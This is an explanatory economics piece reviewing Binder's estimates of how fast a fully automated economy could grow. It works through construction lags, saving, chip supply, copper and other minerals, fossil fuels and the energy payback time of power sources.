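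The last two rows use a different source, the input-output tables that the United States has published since 1947. Binder found 97 products, such as electricity and aluminium, that were similar enough to compare with at least some earlier years. For each one, a computer program selects the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. This is closer to von Neumann's original problem, which allows a choice among several ways of making the same good.

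The program cannot combine only the best features of each year. If it uses a 1972 aluminium smelter, it must also use 1972 methods for the smelter's buildings and legal services, because construction and legal work have changed too much to swap between years. This restriction makes the estimate more conservative.

The comparison is most reliable for goods that statisticians can count in tons or kilowatt-hours. For machinery and other products whose quality changes, Binder has to compare inflation-adjusted sales. If the price index understates how much better a modern machine is, the older method looks cheaper than it was. This problem affects the estimates near 1.8 but not the 1.12 estimate. All of them fall within Binder's central range of 1 to 2 per year.

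### Why the American rate has fallen since 1947

Older methods help because the growth rate that American industry could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Industry has become far more productive since then, but mostly by saving labour. As wages rose, firms installed more equipment so that fewer people could produce the same output. When labour is free, that extra equipment is just more capital that the economy has to reproduce.

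In the two-product economy, suppose an older type of steel mill needs many more workers but only 1.0 machine per yearly unit of steel instead of 1.5. If labour is free, switching to the older mill raises the growth rate without wear from 0.86 to 1.06.

Research on automation supports part of this explanation. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had moved no more tasks from people to machines. They find that machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. But this does not show that industry came to need more capital per unit of output, because better machines can produce more per dollar of capital.

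In the economy as a whole, the ratio of capital to output has mostly stayed roughly constant, and economists have long regarded this as one of the basic regularities of growth. Binder's explanation therefore requires that heavy industry added capital faster than the rest of the economy. His results are consistent with this, because the program takes most heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables.

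Measuring from 1947 may also exaggerate the fall. American firms had invested little in civilian plant during the Depression and the war, so they were producing a lot from a small capital stock. In 1969 the economist Robert Gordon showed that official figures had missed billions of dollars' worth of factories that the government had paid for and private firms operated. If the 1947 data still omit some of that capital, they make that year's methods look more productive than they were. Binder also had to assume that each industry's capital consisted of the same types of equipment in 1947 as in 1963. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

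### Problems with the method

Input-output tables are in dollars, while factories need physical goods. For a single product, this makes no difference. If a machine costs $1,000 and a unit of steel costs $500, a dollar's worth of machines contains 20 cents of steel, and a dollar's worth of yearly steel output needs $3 of machines. The growth rate is still 0.86, and would be the same at any other prices.

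The table doesn't separate the different products an industry sells. A dollar spent on special industrial machinery might buy a bottling line or equipment for making chips, and the table doesn't show which of these would be scarce. The capital data are even less detailed, because official statistics group the 398 industries into about 70, and every industry in a group gets the same ratio of capital to output. Some readers of the series have suggested that advanced chips could be a bottleneck, since making them requires very complex equipment that takes a long time to build. Binder doubts this, because chips are a small part of the capital needed and an automated economy could use simpler ones. But he hasn't studied the question in detail, and he accepts that a broader industry category could hide a bottleneck.

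The figures also value capital at its depreciated value. This is correct if a machine that has lost half its value also produces half as much. But many machines work almost as well as new until shortly before they fail, and lose value mainly because they have fewer years left. A fast-growing economy would have to buy nearly all its machines new. Suppose existing capital is worth 60% of its price when new but produces as much as new capital. New capacity would then cost 1.67 times what the tables imply, and a growth rate of 0.79 would fall to roughly 0.5. Statisticians usually assume that machines lose some efficiency as they age, so the correction is probably smaller.

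The calculation also assumes that doubling every input doubles output. If larger factories are more efficient, growth would be faster. On the other hand, machinery's share of output has to grow sixteenfold, and the table describes the industry only at its present size.

The equation also leaves out land. Ignoring its price is reasonable because buying land uses up no steel or machinery, and preparing a site already counts as construction. The omission matters only if suitable land runs out, which is more likely for mines and solar farms than for factories.

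The calculation counts equipment and buildings but not the experience of the people who run them, and this omission is harder to dismiss. A new chip factory can take many months to produce reliably, even when its owner has built others. The third part of the series adds start-up delays of this kind for 19 industries. AI might shorten these delays, because once a system has learned to run one factory, its owner could copy it to the next, but there is no example of this working for a whole steelworks or chip plant.

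The assumed costs of robots and computing are a smaller weakness than they seem, because output still doubles every 18 months in the column with tenfold costs if plants run around the clock. Full-size humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, roughly the price in that column. Robots that worked at half the speed of people would only double the cost of the same labour, which is also well within the tenfold allowance.

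Computing is more uncertain. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by Joe Carlsmith that about 10^15 calculations per second are enough to match a human brain. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a hundredth of that figure to a hundred times as much. The top of the range is far beyond the tenfold test, and at today's chip prices it would make growth much slower. But the price of computing is falling quickly, and many factory tasks probably need much less computing power than a whole brain does.

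Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts from Binder's analysis that rapid industrial growth is possible, but thinks it shows "very little about its likelihood". Binder assumes full automation and does not try to derive it. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. That is too strong even on his own figures, because a fully automated economy could also grow slowly if its owners consumed most of its output or governments restricted construction.

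Trammell and Korinek's growth models support the same general conclusion as Binder's result, but they do not show how long American machinery takes to reproduce itself. The input-output data provide that figure.

Binder published the series as blog posts and a magazine article, without peer review. He wrote the technical appendices with a lot of help from AI and considers them less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses different methods and tentatively concludes that robots could double their numbers in about a year with current physical technology. Its agreement with Binder's work is mildly reassuring, but the two projects are not wholly independent because Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

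## Construction time, saving and the shift to capital goods

The rates of 0.56 to 0.79 per year for American industry without workers hold only if new factories start producing as soon as their builders have the materials, people consume nothing, and the economy already makes the mix of goods that grows fastest. Construction delays and consumption would lower the growth rate for as long as they lasted. Starting with the wrong mix of industries would delay fast growth by several years but not prevent it.

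### Why delay limits growth

Take an economy with a single kind of capital, each unit of which yields r units of new capital a year. If there is a construction lag of T years, the capital that enters service today comes from the output of T years ago, when the economy was smaller. With steady growth at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), so

g = r × e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the faster the economy grows, the smaller it was T years ago compared with today. With r = 1 and a lag of half a year, the growth rate is 0.70 per year, since e^(−0.35) is 0.70.

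| Yield of capital (r, per year) | Growth with no lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.65 | 1.75 | 1.10 |

A half-year lag lowers the growth rate by 5% when capital yields 0.1 a year, by 30% when it yields 1, and by more than half when it yields 3. Delay therefore matters most when growth is fast. It also reduces the benefit of better machines. With a two-year lag, a tenfold increase in capital's yield raises growth only from 0.43 to 1.10. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) similarly concludes that installation time limits a single industry's growth if installing capital takes much longer than earning the means to reinvest.

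The equation also implies that, at growth rate g, a delay of T years before capital produces anything in effect multiplies its cost by e^(gT). A two-year delay adds 4% to the cost at 2% growth and more than triples it at a growth rate of 0.59 per year.

Construction delays cost so little at today's growth rates that economists have mostly studied them as a cause of booms and slumps. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) credits Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott with showing in 1982 how these delays can amplify changes in technology into business cycles.

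*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to its 398 industries, with one lag for buildings and another for equipment. With a lag of three months for equipment and six for buildings, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.63. It falls to 0.57 if the lag for buildings is one year and to 0.47 if it is two. Even at 0.47, the economy doubles every 18 months.

### How long construction takes

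The average lag is shorter than the construction time because builders use materials throughout a project. If steel and concrete arrive evenly over a one-year project, the average ton arrives six months before completion. The series' main estimate of 0.59 assumes a six-month lag for buildings, which corresponds to a construction time of about a year, though some buildings take much longer.

| Project | Time |
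|---|---|
| Tesla's car factory in Shanghai | 168 days to build |
| Most factories | one to two years |
| TSMC's chip plant in Kumamoto, Japan | 2 years 8 months from start of construction to volume production |
| TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona | about 3.5 years from start of construction to volume production |
| Large solar farm | about a year |
| Gas-fired power station | two to three years |
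| Vogtle 3, a nuclear reactor in Georgia | ten years from first concrete to commercial operation |
| Large power transformer | about three months to make, after a wait of years |

Tesla's Shanghai factory is the usual example of fast construction, and it still took nearly a year to go from groundbreaking in January 2019 to the first deliveries at the end of December. Time spent starting up a finished plant also costs more than time spent building it, because by then all the capital has been invested but isn't yet producing. This problem is worst for chip plants, where owners spend months installing and adjusting equipment after the building is finished.

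Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time*, used newspaper and trade journal reports to measure how long American companies took to build new plants. The average was around two years in most industries, and large projects generally took no longer than small ones. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, found that projects in India took longer, with a median of 2.5 years and one in ten taking ten years or more. In their data, which include canals and airport terminals, a project ten times as large took about 50% longer.

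Fernandes and Rigato mainly find that firms can partly choose how long construction takes. After the Reserve Bank of India audited the country's banks in 2015, some banks had less to lend. Firms that relied on those banks started fewer new projects but finished their existing ones sooner, presumably because they needed the income quickly. Fernandes and Rigato also cite the Pentagon, where crews worked around the clock during the Second World War and the cost rose from a budgeted $35 million to $63 million.

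Firms in an economy growing at 0.59 per year would have a much stronger reason to hurry than those Indian firms. Given the cost of waiting, finishing six months earlier would justify a cost increase of up to e^(0.59 × 0.5) − 1, or 34%, compared with only 2.5% at an interest rate of 5%. Many methods of fast construction that are too expensive today would therefore pay for themselves, but an increase like the Pentagon's 80% would be worthwhile only if it saved at least a full year.

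Some steps would stay slow no matter how much was spent. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and an advanced chip takes about 90 days to make.

### Queues and permits

Buyers of large transformers wait for years, mostly because other customers are ahead of them. Suppose a factory finishes 100 transformers a year and has 300 orders. A new customer waits three years, although each transformer takes only three months to make. The queue ties up very little steel or copper, so it does not belong in the growth equation. But transformer makers have too little capacity, and they need more factories to fix that. Until those are built, the queue can leave other capital idle, such as a finished data centre with no grid connection.

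*Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags* (Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein, 2024) tracked American commercial buildings from first concept to completion. Projects that reached construction had spent an average of about 1.5 years in planning, roughly as long as construction took. Planning typically took around a year in large Californian cities, about twice as long as in those in Texas. This difference suggests that local rules account for part of planning time, which also includes design, financing and waiting for a better market.

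Planning uses few materials, so a steadily growing economy could plan next year's factories before it had the steel for them. Developers abandoned nearly half of the projects in planning, so planners might have to begin about twice as many as they meant to build. That would cost little compared with leaving machinery idle. Permits would limit growth if officials capped the number of projects, or if their decisions were too unpredictable to plan around. Binder's estimates with the fastest construction times make the political assumption that there are no regulatory delays.

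### The turnpike theorem

Even if construction were instant, today's economies could not grow at these rates immediately, because they make too few machines and too many consumer goods. In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow used a long car journey to explain the best way to change this mix. A driver going far does best to take the nearest motorway, or turnpike, even if it is off the direct route, and to leave it close to the destination.

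In the same way, an economy with a distant goal should first shift to the mix of industries that grows fastest, keep that mix for most of the period, and switch to the goods it wants near the end. Shifting into and out of that mix takes a limited amount of time, while the gain from faster growth compounds, so the gain always outweighs the delay if the goal is far enough away. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years would therefore begin with the same steelworks and machine factories as one who wanted electricity. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem.

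A simple calculation shows why the shift need not take long. Suppose investors put a share s of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests all its own output and grows at the rate g. Let k be the value of capital needed per unit of yearly output. The automated sector becomes as large as the original economy, so that total output has doubled, after

t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

With g at 0.59 and k at 3, this takes about four and a half years if investors put in 13% of GDP, roughly the share Americans now invest in physical capital. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes less than 13 years. The automated sector soon provides most of its own investment, so the initial amount has little effect on the date.

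### Binder's transition model

Binder models the shift in more detail by dividing the American economy into 71 industries. At each moment in the model, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to install new capital. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, consumption of every product cannot fall below today's level, and net exports do not change.

He measures the size of the economy by the output of utilities, which are mainly electricity suppliers, because every other industry needs energy and utilities are the slowest to expand of the industries that matter for growth. They expand slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires.

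If plants run around the clock and new capital works immediately, utilities double in 2.4 years. The second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. The table adds construction lags and a limit on the share of GDP invested.

| Largest share of GDP invested | Doubling of utilities | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
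| 50% | First | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 50% | Second | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | First | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 30% | Second | 2.8 years | 3.2 years | more than 3.3 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Investing more than about 70% of GDP does not shorten this time, because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster. Converting existing capital would save a few months at most, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials in old buildings and equipment. Much of that capital is housing, and most of the rest is in use.

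No real economy has such a planner. Binder expects prices to have the same effect, as investors bid against one another for machinery and construction workers and higher prices bring idle factories back into use. The United States changed its mix of output about this fast between 1940 and 1944, when defence spending rose from 2% to more than 40% of GDP. However, the government directed that change and rationed consumer goods, and the new plants made weapons, which do not produce more capital.

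The model also starts with capable robots already designed and investors who act at once. In practice, investors might hesitate for years, and the first automated construction crews would probably be slow. But an economy close to full automation might already have shifted much of its production to machinery, which would shorten the rest of the shift. Binder did not model either effect.

### How much people would save

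Once the economy has the right mix, its growth depends on how much of its output people choose to reinvest. The standard way to work this out comes from the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. Giving up some consumption now brings a return r each year. But people are impatient, and they will be richer later, when a little extra consumption will matter less to them. If each 1% rise in consumption reduces the value of a further unit by θ%, then growth at the rate g reduces it by θg a year. People save until the return just makes up for both effects:

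return = impatience + θ × growth

Rearranging gives the Ramsey rule:

growth = (return − impatience) / θ

Economists call θ the aversion to uneven consumption, because a person with a high θ would rather consume similar amounts every year than consume little now and much more later. For an economy that could grow at 0.59 per year, the return is also 0.59. With impatience of 0.10 per year and a θ of 1.5, the rule gives a growth rate of (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or about 0.33 per year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an illustrative rate of 0.32, which differs only because of rounding. At that rate, output doubles in just over two years.

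The answer is sensitive to both numbers. The series cites estimates of θ from about 1 to 2, which would give growth of 0.49 per year at the low end and 0.25 at the high end. Impatience of 0.10 is high for economics, where 0.01 or 0.02 is more common. But it can include the risk of losing an investment to war or confiscation before it pays off, and that risk might be high in an economy changing this quickly.

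Growing at 0.32 when the maximum is 0.59 means reinvesting about 54% of output after replacing worn-out capital. China saved about half of its GDP around 2010, the highest share of any large economy, and that figure includes spending on replacement. A few oil exporters have saved more, but they put much of it into foreign assets instead of factories at home. Reinvesting more than half of output would therefore set a record for a large economy, though not by a wide margin. In Binder's transition with consumption frozen at today's level, saving passes 60% of GDP by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. He does not expect any real economy to hold consumption down for that long.

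But past saving rates may be a poor guide. Binder points out that people now consume about four fifths of output partly because extra factories would have no workers. With full automation, the return on saving would be many times higher. People could also save a larger share without consuming less than before, because output would be growing quickly. A first doubling in 4.3 years, with half of GDP invested and a half-year lag, is therefore a reasonable guess at what a determined country could do, and rivalry between countries might push investment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 per year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice the size of the second after two years.

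### Would chip production hold everything back?

Robots and automated offices would need computer chips, and some people who follow the AI industry expect chip production to be the main obstacle to fast growth. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It sold 26 in 2019 and 44 in 2024, an increase of about 11% a year. Each machine contains parts from hundreds of specialist suppliers, and a new chip plant takes years to reach full production, so spending more money might not speed up chip production much.

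Such a problem could easily be hidden in input-output tables, because they group lithography machines with other special machinery. AI computing capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the increase came from better designs and from chip plants that had previously served other customers.

Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could still grow quickly if it made them inefficiently. A two-year wait at a growth rate of 0.59 a year more than triples the effective cost of a chip plant. But even if computing and robots both cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy grows at 0.46 a year instead of 0.79, before accounting for construction lags and costlier resources. Builders could also start more chip plants earlier to make up for the delay. Older kinds of chip, made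 without extreme ultraviolet light, could do much of the computing if their owners accepted higher electricity bills.

Starting construction earlier helps once growth is steady and people can foresee what they will need. It does not help in the first few years, when the number of chip plants depends on what companies began building before full automation arrived. The important number in those years is how many workers the existing chips could replace. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 15 million H100s. At Binder's rate of 130 workers for every eight chips, they could replace about 240 million workers, more than the whole American workforce.

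If replacing a worker takes a hundred times as much computing, the top of Carlsmith's range, the same chips could replace only 2.4 million workers. Chip production would then be a severe limit, at least until better software reduced the computing needed. So the dispute depends more on how much computing it takes to do a person's job, which nobody yet knows, than on how fast anyone can build chip plants.

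### Would anyone buy the output?

Another objection is that production depends on what consumers want. Companies make steel because people want cars, and if people's wants grow by only a few per cent a year, sales cannot double every year for long.

Binder answers that most people are far from having all they want. He estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new products. At a growth rate of 0.32 per year, a tenfold increase takes about seven years. Even if people wanted nothing beyond that, output could double more than three times before it met demand.

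Demand also comes from factory owners, who in the fastest-growing economy buy most of the steel and machinery to build more factories. One objection is that investors build factories to make money, and a chain of factories that supply only one another has to end in something that somebody wants. If owners expect a glut of consumer goods, they will stop investing well before it arrives.

The Ramsey rule allows for this. People who have nearly everything they want gain little from extra consumption, so their θ is high. With θ at 10, a return of 0.59 and impatience of 0.10 give growth of only about 5% a year. The objection therefore amounts to claiming that θ would rise steeply as people became richer. We cannot rule that out using the usual estimates of 1 to 2, because they come from people at today's incomes.

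Demand depends on income as well as wants. If machines replaced all workers, wages would disappear and most income would go to the owners of the machines. Output would still generate enough income to buy everything produced, but billions of people who wanted more goods might be unable to pay for them. Growth would then depend on what the owners wanted, or on how much governments taxed them and redistributed the money.

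Governments might also want more output than consumers do. A country that feared its neighbour could keep doubling its output of drones and missiles long after its citizens had enough cars. Output would grow just as fast in an arms race, but living standards might not rise at all.

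## Minerals, fuels and energy

Even with willing buyers, factories need metal and energy, and the Earth can supply only a finite amount of each. This limits how large an economy can become, but not necessarily how fast it can grow before reaching that size.

### Size and speed

People use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts), roughly the output of 18,000 large power stations. Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts. Energy use would have to double about 8.4 times to reach that level, which would take nearly 300 years at 2% growth a year, or less than nine years if it doubled every year.

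The estimate of 6,000 terawatts is too high. It assumes that solar panels cover all 149 million square kilometres of land, including farmland and Antarctica, and that they deliver 40 watts per square metre everywhere, as Binder's panels do at a sunny site. But even a large error in the limit has little effect on when a fast-growing economy would reach it. If only an eighth of that power were available, an economy doubling every year would reach the limit three years sooner.

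Even slow growth eventually reaches a limit. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes a calculation that if today's growth rate continued for three thousand years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support about one person at today's standard of living.

Scarcity can slow growth long before an economy reaches its maximum size. This happens if each additional tonne of metal or barrel of oil takes more machinery and energy to extract, or if companies cannot open mines and wells fast enough.

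### Falling ore grades

Miners tend to work the richest and most accessible deposits first. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so a tonne of copper that once took 50 tonnes of ore now takes 200. Miners have to move even more rock than this, because mills don't recover all the copper and there is barren rock to remove before reaching the ore.

Crushing and grinding the ore takes most of the energy used in mining copper, so the energy needed to mine a tonne of copper roughly doubles when the grade halves. The energy needed for smelting does not rise, because mills first concentrate the ore to about 30% copper whatever its original grade. Binder cites a study of 34 metals which implies that halving the grade raises the energy needed for the whole process by about 50%.

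In practice, the increase has sometimes been smaller. At copper mines that Guiomar Calvo and colleagues studied, grades fell by about 25% in ten years, while energy use rose by 46% and output by 30%. Energy per tonne of copper therefore rose by about 12%, compared with the 33% expected if it were inversely proportional to grade. Better methods have also held prices down. Copper cost about 16 cents a pound in 1900, or around $6 in today's money. The projected average for 2025 on the New York exchange was $4.80, a record before adjusting for inflation, according to *Copper*, the US Geological Survey's yearly summary (Flanagan 2026).

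The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that the costs of extracting copper, nickel, zinc and other scarce metals would jump at some point as ore grades fell, rather than keep rising smoothly. In ore, these metals form distinct mineral grains, which mills can separate from crushed rock. In ordinary rock, their atoms are scattered through other minerals, so extracting them means breaking down the whole rock chemically. Skinner thought that little metal occurred between these two states. Below a certain grade, probably around 0.1% for copper, extraction would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

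This mineralogical barrier is still a hypothesis, because mining companies have little reason to measure copper in rock that is too poor to mine. It would not apply to iron or aluminium, which are major ingredients of ordinary rock.

### How much copper is left

Estimates of the world's remaining copper are much larger when they count resources rather than only reserves. Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies could profitably mine now. Flanagan puts world reserves at 980 million tonnes and mine production at 23 million tonnes a year. Resources also include deposits too costly to mine today and deposits that geologists expect to find. The Geological Survey estimated in 2015 that known deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper and undiscovered deposits another 3.5 billion.

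If extraction starts at Q tonnes a year and grows at a continuous rate g, a supply of R tonnes lasts

t = ln(1 + gR/Q) / g

| Growth of copper mining | Reserves last | All estimated resources last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 years | 217 years |
| 2% a year | 31 years | 84 years |
| Continuous rate of 0.59 per year | 5.5 years | 8.2 years |

At the fast rate, having five times as much copper buys less than three extra years.

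Copper can be reused, unlike fuel, so the size of the stock an economy needs matters most. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far. Binder assumes that nearly all of it is still in use and that an economy twice as large would need twice as much copper. He then estimates how poor the ore would become.

| Size of economy | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
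|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.35 times as much |
| Five times as large | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times as much |
| Ten times as large | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times as much |

The last row is doubtful. An economy ten times as large would need about 8 billion tonnes of copper in use, but past production and all estimated resources add up to less than 6 billion. Binder also puts known resources at 2.1 billion tonnes, which Flanagan explains includes 600 million tonnes already mined. On these figures, the economy could grow about sevenfold before copper ran out. If only about two thirds of the copper ever mined is still in use, as the copper industry estimates, the economy could grow about tenfold. Either way, it could double about three times if every machine contains as much copper as today.

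Engineers do not have to use that much copper. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and motors wound with it are only about 1.3 times larger. Flanagan also lists optical fibre for telecommunications cables and plastic for water pipes as substitutes. Switching would make the economy somewhat less efficient and require a lot of electricity for smelting, about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminium.

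Some rarer metals are harder to replace in particular products. The world produces only seven or eight tonnes of iridium a year, and one common type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt. A year's production is therefore enough for about 19 gigawatts, though manufacturers can use another type that needs no iridium. Dysprosium, a rare earth that helps strong magnets withstand heat, has worse substitutes. Magnets made without any rare earths store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that use them are heavier.

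### What costlier mining does to growth

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much growth would slow if deposits were worse. It multiplies the capital that each mining industry needs and recalculates the growth rate from a baseline of 0.79 per year, which doesn't account for construction delays.

| Industry with higher capital needs | Twice as much | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
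| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Stone, sand and other non-metals | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| All of them | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Metals have little effect on growth because mining accounts for only about 4% of what goes into new capital, and most of the metal in a fast-growing economy is steel. Iron ore is plentiful, and the best ores are only about twice as rich as the worst. Binder expects the capital needed to grow by a factor of two to three for copper and related metals over the first few doublings and about 1.5 for iron, which would lower growth by about 0.02.

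Even a twentyfold increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would leave growth at 0.75. If the effect remained linear, a hundredfold jump at Skinner's barrier would lower growth by about 0.2. That would be a serious loss, but substitutes would probably become worthwhile long before growth fell that far.

### How long a new mine takes

These calculations treat a poor deposit as one that needs more machinery, but mines are also slow to open. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that large mines that opened between 2010 and 2019 took an average of 16.5 years from discovery to first production. S&P Global, a data company, found an average of 15.7 years for 127 mines, and almost 18 years for those that opened in the early 2020s.

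Most of that time goes to exploration and feasibility studies, which cost little compared with construction. In the IEA's data, they took more than 12 years, while construction took four to five. Like factory planning, exploration uses few materials, so companies could do it far in advance. If construction spending is spread evenly over four and a half years, the average dollar is spent 2.25 years before the mine opens. At a growth rate of 0.59, that delay multiplies the cost by e^(0.59 × 2.25), or 3.8.

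This and the higher capital needs that Binder expects make mines about ten times as costly for copper and related metals, and about six times as costly for iron and other ores. Across the table, growth falls by about 0.06 per year. Slow mine construction would therefore reduce growth more than falling ore grades would, but it would not rule out doublings in less than two years.

Mines would be a bigger obstacle in the first few years. Companies could not speed up mines they had not begun to plan, so factories would have to rely on existing mines, scrap and metal diverted from consumer goods. Known copper deposits would last more than five years even at the fast rate, so miners would not need new discoveries at first, but they would have to build mines on those deposits much faster than usual. Indonesia's nickel mines give some idea of what is possible. Their output rose from about 850,000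 tonnes in 2019 to about 2 million in 2023, or about 24% a year, with heavy Chinese investment in new smelters. That is fast for mining, but less than a third of the yearly rise that a growth rate of 0.59 requires.

### Past forecasts of exhaustion

People have predicted mineral shortages before, most famously in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book by Donella Meadows and three colleagues. The book describes a computer model of the world economy in which population and industry grow exponentially while using up a fixed stock of resources and producing pollution. In the model, output and population collapse before 2100 if trends continue unchanged.

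The book also calculated how long various minerals would last. Known copper reserves of 308 million tonnes would be gone in 21 years if use kept growing by 4.6% a year, or in 48 years if reserves were five times as large. Miners have since extracted about twice those 308 million tonnes, yet reserves have tripled. Companies found new deposits and learned to mine poorer ones, and copper use grew about half as fast as assumed.

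The collapse scenario is harder to judge because most of it lies in the future. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared the model with thirty years of data and found that the world had stayed close to the standard scenario. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that recent data best matched two other scenarios, one with twice the original resources and one with rapid technological progress. According to Goff (2025), in *Limits to Growth*, world output in both scenarios peaks by the middle of this century and then falls, more steeply in the first, where the main cause is pollution and climate change.

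A close match between a scenario and the data so far is weak evidence of a coming collapse, because the scenarios mostly agree about the period before growth stops. Goff mainly objects that Herrington, like the original model, gives new technology too small a role. In her technology scenario, progress stalls, although progress is the main reason that earlier forecasts of shortage were wrong.

In the best-known test of such forecasts, the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues in 1980 that $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten would be cheaper in 1990, after inflation. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

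Simon was right about the 1980s, but metal prices rise and fall with booms and recessions, so a single decade is weak evidence about scarcity. Economists later tested the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Copper's long price record is better evidence for Simon's view, since the price fell even as miners turned to ore containing a quarter as much copper.

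All this evidence comes from periods when metal use grew by a few per cent a year. Ore grades fall with each tonne extracted, while better mining methods have taken years to develop. An economy growing at 2% a year would take about 80 years to become five times as large, at which point it would need to mine ore containing 0.25% copper. One that doubled every year would get there in a little over two years, leaving engineers far less time to improve mining methods unless research also sped up. Binder's estimate assumes no improvement in mining, so it does not depend on faster research.

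### Oil, gas and coal

Fuel is a more serious constraint than metal because burning destroys it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts past oil production at about 1,570 billion barrels and the remaining recoverable oil at about 1,500 billion. Based on investment's share of GDP, Binder roughly estimates that a third of past production, about 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital.

An economy four times the size of today's would need three more capital stocks as large as the current one. Building them with today's methods would use 1,500 billion barrels of oil, all the remaining supply, leaving none for cars or aircraft. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the economy would reach that size in about two years and four months.

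*The great energy descent (short version)* argues that oil will limit growth much sooner, noting that companies extract the cheapest oil first and that GDP has closely followed energy use. It also reports that many American oil executives thought US production had already peaked. Production has since set new records. It had also peaked in 1970, but passed that level after companies learned to extract oil from shale. A fixed stock of oil must still run down eventually, but forecasters have repeatedly misjudged how much people could extract.

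Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only about 16% of the recoverable supply. Binder thinks it would begin to run short when the economy was eight to ten times as large as it is now. There is enough coal for many doublings of the economy, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate. Burning just the proved reserves would release roughly 2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to warm the planet by about another 1°C, and total coal resources are about ten times as large as those reserves.

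A fast-growing economy would therefore have to get most of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels within a few doublings. Binder replaces fossil fuels in his model with electricity from a single source at projected 2030 costs. The growth rate is then 0.50 per year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 for today's mix.

This casts some doubt on his main estimate of 0.59, which allows for costlier energy only by doubling the capital needed in mining and fuel extraction. If the economy ran on solar power, the same construction delays would lower the estimate from 0.45 to about 0.40, so output would double every 21 months, compared with every 14 in the main estimate. Even 0.40 may be too high with current technology, because four hours of storage cannot supply electricity through the night.

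### Energy payback time

Solar power slows the economy in this model because panels take a lot of energy to make. The energy payback time is the time a power system needs to produce the energy that was used to build it. Suppose a system produces power P, has a payback time of T years, and devotes a share s of its output to building more of itself. Then

growth rate = s / T

The share of energy that goes into new panels cannot exceed 1, so an economy that relies on this kind of system cannot keep growing faster than 1/T, where T is the payback time. With a payback time of one year, the maximum is 1.0 per year, or a doubling every eight months, but that leaves no energy for anything else. If only a tenth of the energy goes into new panels, growth is 0.10 per year.

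| Energy source | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Rooftop solar in Europe | 0.9 to 1.3 years |
| Rooftop solar in India | 0.44 years |
| Rooftop solar in Canada | 1.4 years |
| Wind turbines | about six months to a year |
| Nuclear power stations | less than a year to more than six years |
| Oil and gas wells | about six weeks |
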